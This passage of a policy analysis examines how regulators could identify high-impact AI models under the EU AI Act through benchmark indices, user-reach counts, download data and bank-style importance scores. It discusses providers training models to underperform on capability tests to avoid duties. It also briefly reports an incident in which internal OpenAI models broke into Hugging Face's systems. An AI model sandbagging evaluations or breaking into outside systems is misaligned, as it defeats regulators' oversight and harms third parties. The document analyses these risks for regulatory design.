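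The analyst then uses principal component analysis to find the first principal component, which is the weighted sum of the four standardised scores on which the models differ most. If models that are good at science questions also tend to be good at mathematics and programming, the component reflects what those results have in common. Hobbhahn and colleagues interpret it as general capability. In their data, the four benchmarks get almost equal weights, from 23% for HumanEval to 26% for MMLU-Pro.

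Converted back to ordinary scores between 0 and 1, the formula is:

score = 3.27 × GPQA-diamond + 2.60 × MMLU-Pro + 2.30 × MATH-level-5 + 1.98 × HumanEval − 5.25

GPQA-diamond has the largest multiplier because the models' scores on it were closest together. The weights imply a standard deviation of about 0.15 for GPQA-diamond and 0.24 for HumanEval, so one extra point on GPQA-diamond is a larger gain relative to the other models. A total of zero is the average for the 33 models.

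For GPT-4o, the calculation is:

3.27 × 0.439 + 2.60 × 0.735 + 2.30 × 0.476 + 1.98 × 0.902 − 5.25 ≈ 0.98

The published score is 0.99 because Hobbhahn and colleagues used unrounded weights. The table gives the same calculation for DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B, with a simple average for comparison.

| | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3 | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 0.735 | 0.763 | 0.732 |
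| GPQA-diamond | 0.439 | 0.551 | 0.359 |
| MATH-level-5 | 0.476 | 0.662 | 0.452 |
| HumanEval | 0.902 | 0.884 | 0.829 |
| Score from the rounded formula | 0.98 | 1.81 | 0.51 |
| Published score | 0.99 | 1.83 | 0.52 |
| Simple average | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.59 |

With GPT-4o as the reference model, DeepSeek-V3 counts as having high-impact capabilities and Llama 3.1 405B doesn't. The 10^25 FLOP threshold gives the opposite result. The simple average ranks the three models in the same order. Hobbhahn and colleagues offer a version with equal weights, which they think loses very little and is easier to explain. A regulator would do well to use it, because a provider that loses a legal dispute over its score will want to know how the regulator calculated it.

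The reference model matters far more than the weights. Nine of the 33 models score at least as high as GPT-4o, but only two score at least as high as OpenAI's o1-preview. Hobbhahn and colleagues call their use of GPT-4o arbitrary, and say that by July 2025 o1 or Claude Sonnet 4 would have been more realistic. They leave the choice to the authority. It would have to decide how far a model can fall below the best one and still count as one of the "most advanced", which no statistical method can determine.

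The formula also measures the level of ability much more than its breadth. A model with perfect scores on the other three benchmarks and zero on GPQA-diamond would get 1.63, well above GPT-4o. A regulator that cares about weaknesses again has to look at the separate benchmark results.

### How far to trust the ranking

The first component explains 69% of the variance in models' standardised scores on the four benchmarks, the second 18% and the third 6%. A single number therefore captures most of the variation between models but misses a good deal, such as when a model is much better at programming than at science.

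Hobbhahn and colleagues checked whether changing the data would change the ranking. They used Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings agree on every pair of models and −1 if they disagree on every pair. Thirty-three models form 528 pairs.

| Change | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|
| Random noise added to every score, standard deviation 0.025 | 0.97 |
| The same, standard deviation 0.05 | 0.91 |
| One benchmark removed | 0.91 to 0.93 |
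| Two benchmarks removed | 0.80 to 0.88 |
| Five random models removed | 0.997 |
| 20 random models removed | 0.98 |
| 30 random models removed | 0.81 |

Removing one benchmark reverses the order of 18 to 23 of the 528 pairs. Hobbhahn and colleagues conclude that the method is robust enough for practical purposes, though they call the tests preliminary.

The ranking as a whole is stable, but most pairs of models are easy to order. For example, it would take a lot of noise to put a weak model from 2023 above o1-preview. A regulator mainly needs stability around the threshold, where the results are less reassuring. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 on each benchmark produces noise with a standard deviation of about 0.26 in a model's total, and four models are within that distance of GPT-4o. One of them, Mistral Large, would have overtaken GPT-4o if it had scored 1.6 percentage points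 higher on GPQA-diamond.

A stable ranking can also be wrong, and the published table contains some obvious errors. DeepSeek-R1 comes third from last, with a score of −2.66, far below the older DeepSeek-V3. Hobbhahn and colleagues explain that R1 kept running out of tokens before giving an answer. It got 7% on GPQA-diamond, where guessing among the four options would give about 25%.

Llama 2 7B has the opposite problem. It scores 0.733 on the hardest mathematics problems, slightly above o1-preview and far above GPT-4o, but its MMLU-Pro score is worse than guessing would give. The mathematics result is not believable for a small model from 2023, and without it the model's total would drop from −1.75 to about −3.44. Llama 2 13B scores zero on three benchmarks and exactly the same as the 7B model on the fourth. Hobbhahn and colleagues filled in a few missing results with statistical estimates,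 which might explain some of this, but they don't mark which results are estimates.

They present the table as a proof of concept with known failures, so it would be unfair to judge the method by these rows alone. But any regulator testing dozens of models would make mistakes of this kind. The mistakes also affect the results for other models, because the averages and weights come from the whole table. Someone who knows the models can easily spot the mistake in DeepSeek-R1's result. Before release, a new model has no earlier results to compare it with, so nobody could spot a mistake that way.

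### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The JRC method needs a result for every model on every benchmark, but the Epoch Capabilities Index, used earlier to compare models trained with different amounts of compute, can combine results from models that took different sets of tests. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) sets out the index's statistical basis, using 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs.

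The idea comes from item response theory, which examiners use to compare students who sat different exams. If two models took different tests but both tests overlap with those that other models took, the overlaps show which test was harder. The current formula, in Epoch AI's *Methodology*, is:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

A model scores 50% on average when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. The slope determines how quickly the score rises as capability increases. Two benchmarks, WeirdML and ARC-AGI, have the same difficulty of 145.4 but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. A model must gain about 35 index points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but only about 13 on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI is therefore better at separating models whose capability is close to its difficulty, while WeirdML is useful over a wider range. The units are arbitrary, with Epoch AI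 setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

The version of the index that Epoch AI used until November 2026 ranked the three models from the JRC example in the same order. The ranges are Epoch AI's confidence intervals.

| Model | Index score | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, March 2025 version | 136.5 | 131.6 to 139.2 |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 version | 128.3 | 117.9 to 130.6 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 127.7 | 114.7 to 131.0 |

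DeepSeek-V3's lead looks solid, although this version is later than the one Hobbhahn and colleagues probably tested. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B are too close to separate, so a rule that classified one and exempted the other would rely on a difference that a much larger body of evidence can't confirm.

Epoch AI revised the method on 4 November 2026, according to its publications list, *Our latest work*. The original version used the single set of values that best fitted the scores. The new Bayesian version calculates how probable each possible value is and gives every model a range with a 90% probability of containing its capability. It also allows some benchmarks to be noisier than others. Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, gives better-justified estimates of uncertainty as one reason for the change. This is an improvement for regulators because they can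 estimate how likely a model's capability is to be above a threshold, not just whether its best estimate is.

The new formula can't handle scores of exactly 0% or 100%, so Epoch AI replaces them with 0.1% and 99.9%. Tim H (2026) objects in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that the results depend on this choice. On a benchmark with ARC-AGI's slope, a score of 99.9% implies a capability 33 points above the benchmark's difficulty, while 99% implies only 22. Other results and the allowance for noise reduce the effect, but the most capable models have the largest number of perfect scores, so the problem is likely to be worst for the models a regulator cares about most.

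Like the JRC score, the index describes a model's level with one number. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model can get a low score despite being very good in its own field. A single number also leaves out differences in how models do on particular benchmarks. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which involves images, while Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench.

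Separate indices for different fields help measure breadth. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives GPT-6 Astra an overall score of 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 164, but in software engineering Fable 5.1 leads by 167 to 164. A regulator worried about mathematics and one worried about software would therefore rank different models first.

Small differences in the overall score deserve little weight, because Epoch AI recalculates it for all models when new results arrive. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in the Epoch AI newsletter *The Epoch Brief*, gave Fable 5.1 a score of 166 in October, two points more than Lee did. The score also depends on who does the testing. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November, report a record score of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, but the model scores 179.4 on Anthropic's internal version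 of the index.

A high score also doesn't mean that a model can do a job. Epoch AI tried six models, including the top two on the index, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on real tasks from its own work. It reported in November that none met the standard it expects of employees.

### Saturation

A benchmark no longer shows which model is best once every leading model gets nearly everything right. Researchers call such a benchmark saturated. Epoch AI finds that saturation usually takes one to three years, and Ho and colleagues note that it often takes only months.

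Hobbhahn and colleagues propose treating a benchmark as saturated when the three most capable models score within one percentage point of the maximum. They would review the benchmarks, the reference model and the testing instructions every six months, and replace any saturated benchmark.

Many benchmarks have errors in their answer keys, however, so the maximum achievable score may be lower than it appears. If 5% of the answers are wrong, a perfect model gets about 95%, and the benchmark would never count as saturated under the rule. Hobbhahn and colleagues would let the regulator lower the maximum in such cases. Someone would have to check the questions first, and such checks can find many problems. In October 2026, Mantell and Stewart reported that Epoch AI had graded one benchmark as verified and three as flawed, and lacked the information to judge four others.

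In 2025, Hobbhahn and colleagues doubted some of the benchmarks they had chosen. They thought HumanEval might have become saturated by May and that MMLU-Pro was close to saturation. In February, models could still improve on GPQA-diamond and MATH-level-5, although OpenAI's o3-mini had already reached 95% on MATH-level-5.

On the index, o3-mini scored 141 and the leading models of autumn 2026 scored between about 166 and 174. The table uses this gap to estimate the later models' results, starting from o3-mini's results in the JRC study and applying the index formula with WeirdML's shallow slope of 0.08. A steeper slope would bring the estimates even closer to 100%.

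| Benchmark | o3-mini, early 2025 | Expected at 166 | Expected at 174 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 79.2% | 96.6% | 98.2% |
| GPQA-diamond | 66.2% | 93.5% | 96.5% |
| MATH-level-5 | 95.2% | 99.3% | 99.6% |
| HumanEval | 97.0% | 99.6% | 99.8% |

These are rough estimates, not test results. They don't account for guessing or faulty questions, and they combine index scores from before and after the revision, but small errors would not change the conclusion. MATH-level-5 and HumanEval almost certainly no longer separate the leading models, and MMLU-Pro probably doesn't either. GPQA-diamond might still show a gap of a few points, some of which would come from faulty questions. The worked formula therefore no longer works for finding the most advanced models, although it can still identify models that are well behind.

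SWE-bench Verified and MLE-bench are harder to judge because the JRC study gives no scores for them. In Lee's figures, the leading models still differ in software engineering, but Epoch AI measures this by combining several benchmarks, so the figures don't show whether SWE-bench Verified alone would separate the models. A regulator adopting the method now should keep its statistical analysis but start with harder benchmarks.

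### Deliberate underperformance

Developers usually want high scores, and some train their models to do well on popular benchmarks. Epoch AI sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models do this more. But once a high score brings extra legal duties, a developer with a model near the threshold has a reason to want a low score.

Hobbhahn and colleagues describe two ways a provider could get a misleadingly low score. It could train the model to do badly, either in general or on one benchmark, or it could leave the model unchanged and test it badly, for example with poor tools. They would forbid providers to train on the test questions, whether to raise or lower the score, and would rely on statistical checks and whistleblowers to catch violations. If the regulator got a much better result with the same method, that result would replace the provider's. The regulator could also keep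 some test questions secret.

They also expect reputation to discourage cheating, since a low score makes a model look bad to customers. This argument is strongest when a provider would have to make the whole model worse to lower its score. It is less convincing when the provider only has to test the model poorly, because it could send the regulator low scores, advertise higher ones, and attribute the difference to better prompts. A regulator should therefore compare the scores it receives with the ones the provider advertises.

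One of their suggestions makes cheating easier. To save money, they would test models on MMLU-Pro first and stop testing any that score below 65%. Models that pass would take GPQA-diamond and MATH-level-5, with cut-offs of 40% and 45%, and only those that pass again would take the remaining benchmarks. They stress that these percentages are only illustrations. On the full set, DeepSeek-V3 would have to drop from 55% to under 30% on GPQA-diamond to get below GPT-4o's total by doing badly on a single benchmark, which would look suspicious next to its other results. With early stopping, a drop from 76% to just under 65% on MMLU-Pro would be enough, and there would be fewer other results to compare it with. Running the full set on a random sample of the models that fail a cut-off would reduce this risk at little cost.

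An honest mistake can have the same effect. DeepSeek-R1 ran out of tokens and scored 50% on MMLU-Pro in the JRC table, which would have removed it from the procedure at the first step. A provider could produce that result on purpose by setting a low limit on answer length. The proposed instructions for the four question-and-answer tests specify the prompt style, output randomness and number of runs, but not that limit. The regulator should set one and ask for the model's full answers as well as its scores, because unfinished answers are easy to spot.

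## Estimating distribution before a model is released

A model's test scores don't depend on how many people use it, but some harms grow with the number of users. A slight bias towards one political party matters far more in a chatbot with tens of millions of users than in one with a thousand. In *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (2025), another study for the JRC, Röttger, Hovy and colleagues treat such biases as the main risk of wide use. Even a mediocre model can have them, so tests of ability will not identify every model that poses this risk.

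### Counting the people who use a model

Röttger and colleagues define reach as the number of people who interact directly with a given model. This includes people who type questions into a chatbot and programmers whose software sends the model requests, but not people who only read an article the chatbot wrote. The researchers exclude indirect exposure because otherwise almost every internet user would count as a user of every major model. Their definition makes reach countable, but it misses some of the people with the most at stake. For example, a job applicant may never interact with the model that rejects their CV.

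One proposal for an app or website is to count the registered users who send more than N requests to a specific model within a period T, with a month suggested for T. The proposal does not fix N, but N should be above 1, to exclude people who try the model once, and low enough to include casual users. The choice of N can change the estimate a lot. If 10 million people use an app in a month and 4 million of them send only one or two requests, setting N at 2 gives a reach of 6 million.

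Where people can use the model without registering, the count relies on IP addresses, the numbers that identify internet connections. Röttger and colleagues expect slightly more error here, since one person may use several addresses. A whole office can also share one address.

Users are harder to count when they reach the model through an application programming interface (API), which lets other software send it requests. The number of requests is a poor guide to the number of users, because a single company can make two million requests by having the model sort two million invoices. Counting API keys, the codes that identify a customer's software, is also unreliable, because one customer can create many keys and a key is not tied to a particular model. Röttger and colleagues therefore propose counting the customers who send a model more than N requests.

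That count can be far too low. Suppose a developer's chat app has 1.2 million users in a month and 5,000 customers use its API. One of those customers is a bank that uses the model in its own app, which has 2 million users. The developer would count 1,205,000 users. Röttger and colleagues would have the bank report its users as well, which brings the total to 3,205,000.

Adding reports together counts some people twice. The bank is counted both as an API customer and through its 2 million users, which makes no difference to the total. But if 300,000 of the bank's customers also use the chat app, the total is about 10% too high. Röttger and colleagues expect double counting to be negligible overall. That is plausible for a model that people use mainly through one app, but less so for one built into a phone, a search engine and office software that the same people use every day.

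Under their proposal, every company that makes a model available to enough people would report its figures monthly, and the regulator would total them for each model. They expect the reporting threshold to be in the thousands of users, which would cover hundreds of companies. A model's reach might start to count as a risk factor at millions of users. Nobody knows the real distribution yet, so they suggest collecting reports for several months before setting either threshold.

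They do not address whether the AI Act allows any of this, which is a serious gap. A bank that uses someone else's model is not normally the model's provider under the Act, but the count would be badly wrong without the bank's report.

The method also counts each version of a model separately, so if a developer replaces its model every few months, the count restarts from zero each time, even if the same people keep using the same app.

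### The thresholds of 10,000 and 45 million

Under Annex XIII(f) of the Act, a model is presumed to have a high market impact once it "has been made available to" 10,000 registered business users in the EU. The Act does not define a registered business user, and it is unclear whether a business must use the model to count or only have access to it.

Suppose a cloud company with 30,000 business customers in the EU adds a new model to its catalogue, and 1,200 of them try it. The model passes the threshold on its first day if access is enough, but falls far short if the businesses have to use it. The wording fits access better, since a shop makes goods available to its customers whether or not they buy them. On that reading, the threshold is a poor measure of how much people use a model, but a developer can check before release whether its model will pass by looking at its contracts.

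The word "registered" is hard to apply to open-weight models. If anyone can download a model without an account, every business in Europe has access to it without being registered. It is also unclear whether a business counts if it registered with a software company whose product contains the model. The count also ignores the size of a business, so a self-employed translator and a bank with 50,000 employees each count as one business user.

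The Digital Services Act (DSA), which Bommasani uses as a precedent, instead counts people and sets its threshold at 45 million monthly users of an online service. Gülen (2025), in *ChatGPT search hits 41 million monthly active users in Europe*, reports that a person counts after engaging with the service at least once in the period, so the count includes one-off visitors, whom Röttger and colleagues would exclude.

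The European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* reports that ChatGPT was designated a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026, which makes it subject to the DSA's strictest rules. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that it is the first generative AI service subject to these rules. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply. OpenAI's help page *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* reports that ChatGPT's search function averaged about 185.6 million monthly EU users in the six months to 30 September 2026, more than four times the threshold for designation.

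Even this figure does not measure the reach of any single model. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) point out in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that ChatGPT can answer without searching the web, so its search users are only some of its users. They add that the Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service" and does not appear to have separated its functions in the designation. OpenAI also offers several models through ChatGPT and keeps replacing them, and outsiders cannot divide the 185.6 million users by model.

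The designation took a long time. OpenAI published a figure of 120.4 million monthly users on 22 October 2025. Agence Europe's *With its 120 million monthly users, ChatGPT could be included in platforms* reported that figure but still called designation hypothetical, because ChatGPT was not strictly a search service. The Commission was still assessing the question the following April, when the figure had reached about 159 million, according to *OpenAI user growth revives questions over classification under EU digital law* (Brandstätter, 2026). The strictest duties will therefore begin more than 14 months after OpenAI reported a number far above the threshold. That delay is tolerable for a service that lasts many years, but a developer might replace a model several times in the same period.

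### What Hugging Face downloads record

Nobody can directly count the users of an open-weight model, so researchers often use instead the download counts from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing such models.

A download recorded on Hugging Face may not involve fetching the model itself. According to Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats*, the site counts every request for certain files, by default a short settings file called config.json, including requests that only ask for information about the file. Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* adds that the figures include repeat downloads by the same user.

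Many of these requests come from software. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) reports that vLLM, a program for running language models, automatically downloads a small, outdated model called OPT-125M as part of its tests. The researchers had access to more precise records and counted only one download per user per day. Old models still had implausibly high totals, so for many analyses they counted only downloads in a model's first year.

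Automated traffic inflates the download counts of small models most. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) estimates that a model with 1.5 billion parameters routinely gets 10 to 50 times as many downloads as one with 400 billion, because it is cheaper to run and testing software loads it more often. By 23 May 2026, the small Qwen3-VL-2B-Instruct had 206.8 million downloads and DeepSeek-R1 had 24.8 million, but the difference does not establish that the small model had eight times as many users.

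Other errors make the counts too low. A company can download a model once and serve it to millions of people. Cloud companies keep their own copies, and people can get models from other sites such as ModelScope. Within about a month of its release, Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash rose from zero to 27.2% of open-model use on OpenRouter, which routes requests to many companies' models. Lambert and Brand found no comparable rise in its Hugging Face downloads.

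Copies on Hugging Face itself cause a similar problem. Among models created in the year to August 2025, 16.4% of downloads went to lmstudio-community, a group that repackages other developers' models, compared with 9.6% to DeepSeek's own pages. Longpre and colleagues can credit such downloads to the original model only when they know which model the copy came from.

Downloads on Hugging Face are also extremely concentrated. *Forecasting Open-Weight AI Model Growth on HuggingFace* (Bhandari, Chen and Gao, 2025) reports that 249 of 714,018 models, or 0.035%, accounted for 80% of downloads. A regulator can therefore ignore most models on the site, although being one of those 249 does not prove that many people use a model.

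Lambert and Brand defend downloads as a measure because other usage data show the same trends. Their argument holds for large groups of models. For example, downloads and OpenRouter data both show Chinese models overtaking American ones in 2025. *Learning From the Best* (2026), a study of what makes models popular, likewise found that removing the most downloaded models hardly changed its results. But a regulator has to judge one model at a time, and a single model's count can be very wrong, as MiMo's was. OpenRouter is not a neutral check either, since Longpre and colleagues consider its range of models and users too limited.

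Röttger and colleagues reject all such public proxies, including downloads, likes, search volume, news coverage and social media mentions. None of them shows how many people in the EU use a specific model in a given month, or when that number falls below a threshold again. Some are easy to inflate, and closed models have no download counts. Röttger and colleagues also reject surveys, because people may know that they use ChatGPT but not which version of which model they are using.

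A legal threshold should not depend on downloads, but they can help a regulator decide which developers to question. Hugging Face sells organisations a detailed, anonymised log of requests for their models, which a regulator could ask to see. Company reports can also miss usage, because a model that runs entirely on a phone may send no requests for the phone maker to count.

### Forecasts from early downloads

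Some researchers try to predict a model's later popularity from its first days or weeks. Lambert and Brand compare each model with others of similar size:

relative adoption = the model's downloads after t days ÷ the tenth-highest count in its size class after t days

They calculate this score at seven points between 7 and 365 days after release. Qwen3.5-4B had 166,000 downloads after a week, when the tenth-highest count was about 24,000, so it scored almost 7.

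| Model | After 7 days | Later score |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 19.19 | 20.31 after 180 days |
| MiniMax M2.1 | 4.16 | 0.78 after 90 days |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1.64 | 9.55 after 90 days |

The first week gave the right picture for gpt-oss-120b. It would have misled anyone choosing between the other two.

Bhandari and colleagues borrow a formula that describes how scientific papers collect citations. They use it mainly for the number of fine-tuned versions that other people make of a model:

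versions after t months = e^(fitness × progress) − 1

In the formula, "fitness" is the model's appeal compared with others. "Progress" rises from 0 to 1 along an S-shaped curve, and two more numbers determine when the rise happens and how long it lasts. The formula fits many models reasonably well, but it could not be fitted to several of the most popular, including Llama 3.1 8B.

Bhandari and colleagues' method did much worse at predicting downloads. From 20 days of data, it predicted that DeepSeek-R1 would reach 1.3 billion downloads within 75 days. Lambert and Brand counted 24.8 million sixteen months after the model's release, about one-fiftieth of the forecast. The two teams processed their data differently, but this is unlikely to explain the gap. The forecast should have looked suspicious from the start, because Longpre and colleagues counted only 2.2 billion downloads for 851,000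 models over five years.

### Forecasting before release

Before release, a model has no downloads or users to count. *Cold-Start Forecasting of New Product Life-Cycles via Conditional Diffusion Models* (Zhou, Zhang et al., 2026) presents a method that can make a forecast at this stage from the model's developer, its size, whether users must accept terms before downloading it, and the record of similar models. The method produces a range of possible paths and narrows it as the first data arrive.

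Their test on AI models covered only 12 models and 24 periods in which one of them was on Hugging Face's list of trending models. It measured likes per day, not users. The average error was 16% lower than the best competing method's, but the forecasts already had five days of data. Every model in the test had also become popular enough to trend, which nobody knows about a new model in advance. Still, leaving out the records of similar models increased the error by 13%, while leaving out the model's own characteristics increased it by 5%.

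For a developer with an existing product, the closest comparison is the model the new one will replace. A simple low case assumes that the number of users stays the same, and a high case assumes that it grows by the same factor as in the previous period. The table applies both rules to ChatGPT search in the EU, which had 11.2 million monthly users in the six months to October 2024 and 41.3 million in the six months to March 2025. All figures in the table are in millions.

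| Figure to forecast | Low: no growth | High: same growth factor | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published October 2025 | 41.3 | 152 | 120.4 |
| Published April 2026 | 120.4 | 351 | 159.1 |
| Six months to September 2026 | 159.1 | 210 | 185.6 |

The actual figure fell between the low and high cases each time. Three results from one successful product prove little, and the low case would have to be lower for a service that is losing users. But the results do show the danger of assuming that rapid growth will continue, since the high case for April 2026 was more than twice the actual figure.

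Distribution also depends on where people will encounter the new model. Microsoft's *EU Digital Services Act information* lists about 155 million monthly EU users for its search engine Bing in the second half of 2025. On a search engine of that size, a new model would gain 31 million users if it answered by default and one visitor in five used it regularly, but about 1.6 million if visitors had to press a button and one in a hundred did. The definition of reach is hard to apply to someone who types an ordinary search and gets an AI summary, since they have given the model an input but may not have meant to use a model.

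Contracts with cloud companies and device makers set an upper limit on how many people or businesses each partner can bring. The forecaster then has to estimate how many will use the model, and when. For example, a phone maker may have sold 10 million phones but plan to add the model only in next year's update.

Price affects how many existing users get the new model. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reports more than 1 billion weekly ChatGPT users and a free version with advertising. A model in the free version could reach most of them within weeks, while one reserved for subscribers would reach far fewer. The forecast also needs a date, because the number of users changes quickly. In Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's* (2026), an OpenAI manager puts active users at 1.2 billion, 200 million more than two months earlier.

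The licence determines whether other companies can offer the model. An open licence adds users whom the developer cannot count. In Zhou and colleagues' forecasts, however, requiring people to accept terms before downloading a model lowered its expected adoption and made it less certain how widely it would be adopted.

### An illustrative example

These pieces combine into a simple sum:

reach = the total, over all channels, of (people using the channel × share who use the new model) − people counted twice

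The developer and all the numbers in this example are invented. The developer has a chat app with 6 million monthly users in the EU and is about to replace the model behind it. It is negotiating with a search engine operator and has a contract with a phone maker. The forecast is for six months after release.

| Channel | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| Chat app, 6 million users | Subscribers only, 5%: 0.3 million | Everyone, after 20% growth: 7.2 million |
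| Search engine, 40 million users | Optional button, 1%: 0.4 million | Default, 20%: 8 million |
| Phones, 10 million owners | 5%: 0.5 million | 30%: 3 million |
| Other companies' products, through the API | 0.5 million | 4 million |
| Copies that other companies host | None, closed licence | 1 million, open licence |
| Total | 1.7 million | 23.2 million |
| Share counted twice | 10% | 30% |
| Estimated reach | 1.5 million | 16 million |

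If the regulator treats reach as important above 5 million users, this forecast can't show whether the model will pass that threshold. But most of the gap between the low and high estimates comes from two decisions, about who gets the model in the chat app and whether the search engine uses it by default. If the developer gives it to everyone in the app and the search engine agrees only to an optional button, the range narrows to between 6.7 and 10.9 million, all above the threshold. This leaves the other assumptions unchanged, including no growth for the app in the low case. A regulator should therefore ask for the release plan before asking for a forecast, and ask again if the plan changes.

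The threshold of 10,000 business users requires a separate estimate. Suppose the model will also be in the catalogue of a cloud company with 30,000 business customers in the EU, and that 4% of them (1,200) use it in the low case and 40% (12,000) in the high case. The model exceeds the threshold in both cases if having access is enough to count as a business user, but only in the high case if a business must actually use the model.

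A developer that wants to avoid heavier duties has a reason to forecast few users. It has the opposite incentive when talking to investors, so a regulator could ask for the forecasts it gave them. The regulator could also check how many chips the developer has reserved for answering users, since a company that expects 1.5 million users has little reason to rent enough computing for 16 million.

### Models that never leave the developer

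Some models have no release plan because the developer intends to use them only inside the company. Such a model may reach a few hundred or a few thousand employees, but it can affect many more people, for example by writing the code of the company's products or producing training material for its other models. If a developer distils an internal model into one that 100 million people use, some of the internal model's biases may reach all of them. Under Röttger and colleagues' definition, those people count only towards the released model's reach.

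An internal model can also do harm directly. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face's computer systems. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) quotes OpenAI's report on the incident, which found that an "internal-only research model had the broadest confirmed role". Counting users would not have drawn attention to that model.

The number of requests is more useful for judging an internal model, although it is a misleading count of people. Hundreds of copies of the model can work day and night with hardly anyone typing a question. A regulator would learn more from the volume of that work, the systems the model can access and its role in building other models than from the number of staff with an account.

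Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act's duties cover models that companies keep in-house. Andrš argues that they may, and that companies cannot assume these models are exempt. Andrš considers the question especially important when companies use AI to develop its own successors.

Zhang Ying takes a narrower view in Huxiu's *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026), a Chinese commentary on unreleased models. Zhang argues that the model in the Hugging Face incident falls outside the rules because the Act excludes pre-market research models and a company becomes a provider only when it first supplies a model on the EU market. Zhang considers this a flaw in the law. The Commission might still designate such a model on its own initiative, but Zhang doubts that the provider's duties would fully apply to pre-release tests.

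Recital 97 of the Act exempts a company's own model when the company uses it for purely internal processes that are not essential for providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. An experimental model that the company tests and deletes fits this exemption well, but a model that writes much of the code for a commercial chatbot does not, nor does one that breaks into another company's systems. The exemption supports Andrš's reading, because it would make little sense if internal use could never bring a model under the Act. But a recital cannot override the definitions in the articles, so Zhang's reading remains the safer prediction for a model that a company uses only for research.

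American states have started to regulate development more directly. According to Zhang, California's SB 53 counts the compute used to retrain a model, and an Illinois law passed in July 2026 lists development itself as a trigger for obligations. The main disclosure duties in both states still begin when a developer deploys a new or substantially changed model. Both states cover internal use separately, California through risk assessments that large developers must make and Illinois through yearly outside audits.

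## Checking the indicators against market importance

A forecast of user numbers covers only part of a model's market importance, which also depends on the revenue and products that rely on the model and on how hard it would be to replace. Bank regulators have measured something similar since the 2008 financial crisis, using a score to identify the banks whose failure would do the most damage to the world economy.

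### How bank regulators score importance

The Basel Committee's *Global systemically important banks*, a chapter of the international rules for bank supervision, sets out the method. It measures how much damage a bank's failure would do and deliberately leaves out how likely the failure is. Five categories count for 20% each: size, interconnectedness, substitutability, complexity and cross-border activity. All except size combine several indicators. For each indicator:

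score = the bank's amount ÷ the total for all banks in the sample × 10,000

The sample includes the 75 largest banks in the world. The Basel Committee's data page, *Global systemically important banks (G-SIB)*, puts their total exposures (the measure of size) at €112,282 billion at the end of 2024. A bank with exposures of €2,000 billion therefore scores 178 for size. If it also scores 186 for cross-border activity, 154 for interconnectedness, 210 for substitutability and 120 for complexity, its average is 170. This is above the cutoff of 130, so the bank counts as systemically important. It falls in the lowest group, from 130 to 229, and has to hold extra capital of 1%, with more required in each higher group.

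The Committee found in 2013 that substitutability was affecting the results more than it had intended, because a few banks dominate payments and the safekeeping of clients' assets, so it capped that category at 500 points. Since the category makes up a fifth of the score, being hard to replace can add at most 100 points toward a bank's total, which is less than the cutoff. A specialist with 900 points for substitutability and 30 in every other category would score 204 without the cap but only 124 with it. Supervisors can still add such a bank by judgement, but the Committee expects them to do so rarely.

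### Which parts carry over to AI models

| Category | What it captures for a bank | Counterpart for an AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Share of all banks' exposures | Share of all models' users, tokens or revenue |
| Interconnectedness | Debts to other financial institutions and claims on them | Products that use the model, and other models that learn from its output |
| Substitutability | Services that clients would struggle to get elsewhere | The time customers would need to move to another model, and what they would lose |
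| Complexity | Derivatives and hard-to-value assets that slow the winding-up of a failed bank | No close counterpart |
| Cross-border activity | Claims and liabilities abroad | Users and customers in each country |

Complexity has no close counterpart because a developer can switch off a closed model in minutes. Moving the customers takes longer, but substitutability already covers that. Interconnectedness applies in only one direction. Two banks that owe each other money can bring each other down. A faulty model harms the products that use it, but the failure of one of those products has little effect on the model.

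A cap on substitutability would make less sense for AI. If a mid-sized model handled most of Europe's medical transcription and hospitals would need a year to replace it, that difficulty would be the main reason to worry.

Size is hard to measure because the formula needs a total for the whole market, and AI developers, unlike large banks, do not have to publish their figures every year. Researchers mostly rely on OpenRouter, which publishes the number of tokens each model handles. Its data leave out ChatGPT, other consumer apps and large companies with their own contracts. OpenRouter is also fairly small. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, put its 2025 volume at just over 100 trillion tokens, about as many as Microsoft's Azure AI service handled in a single quarter.

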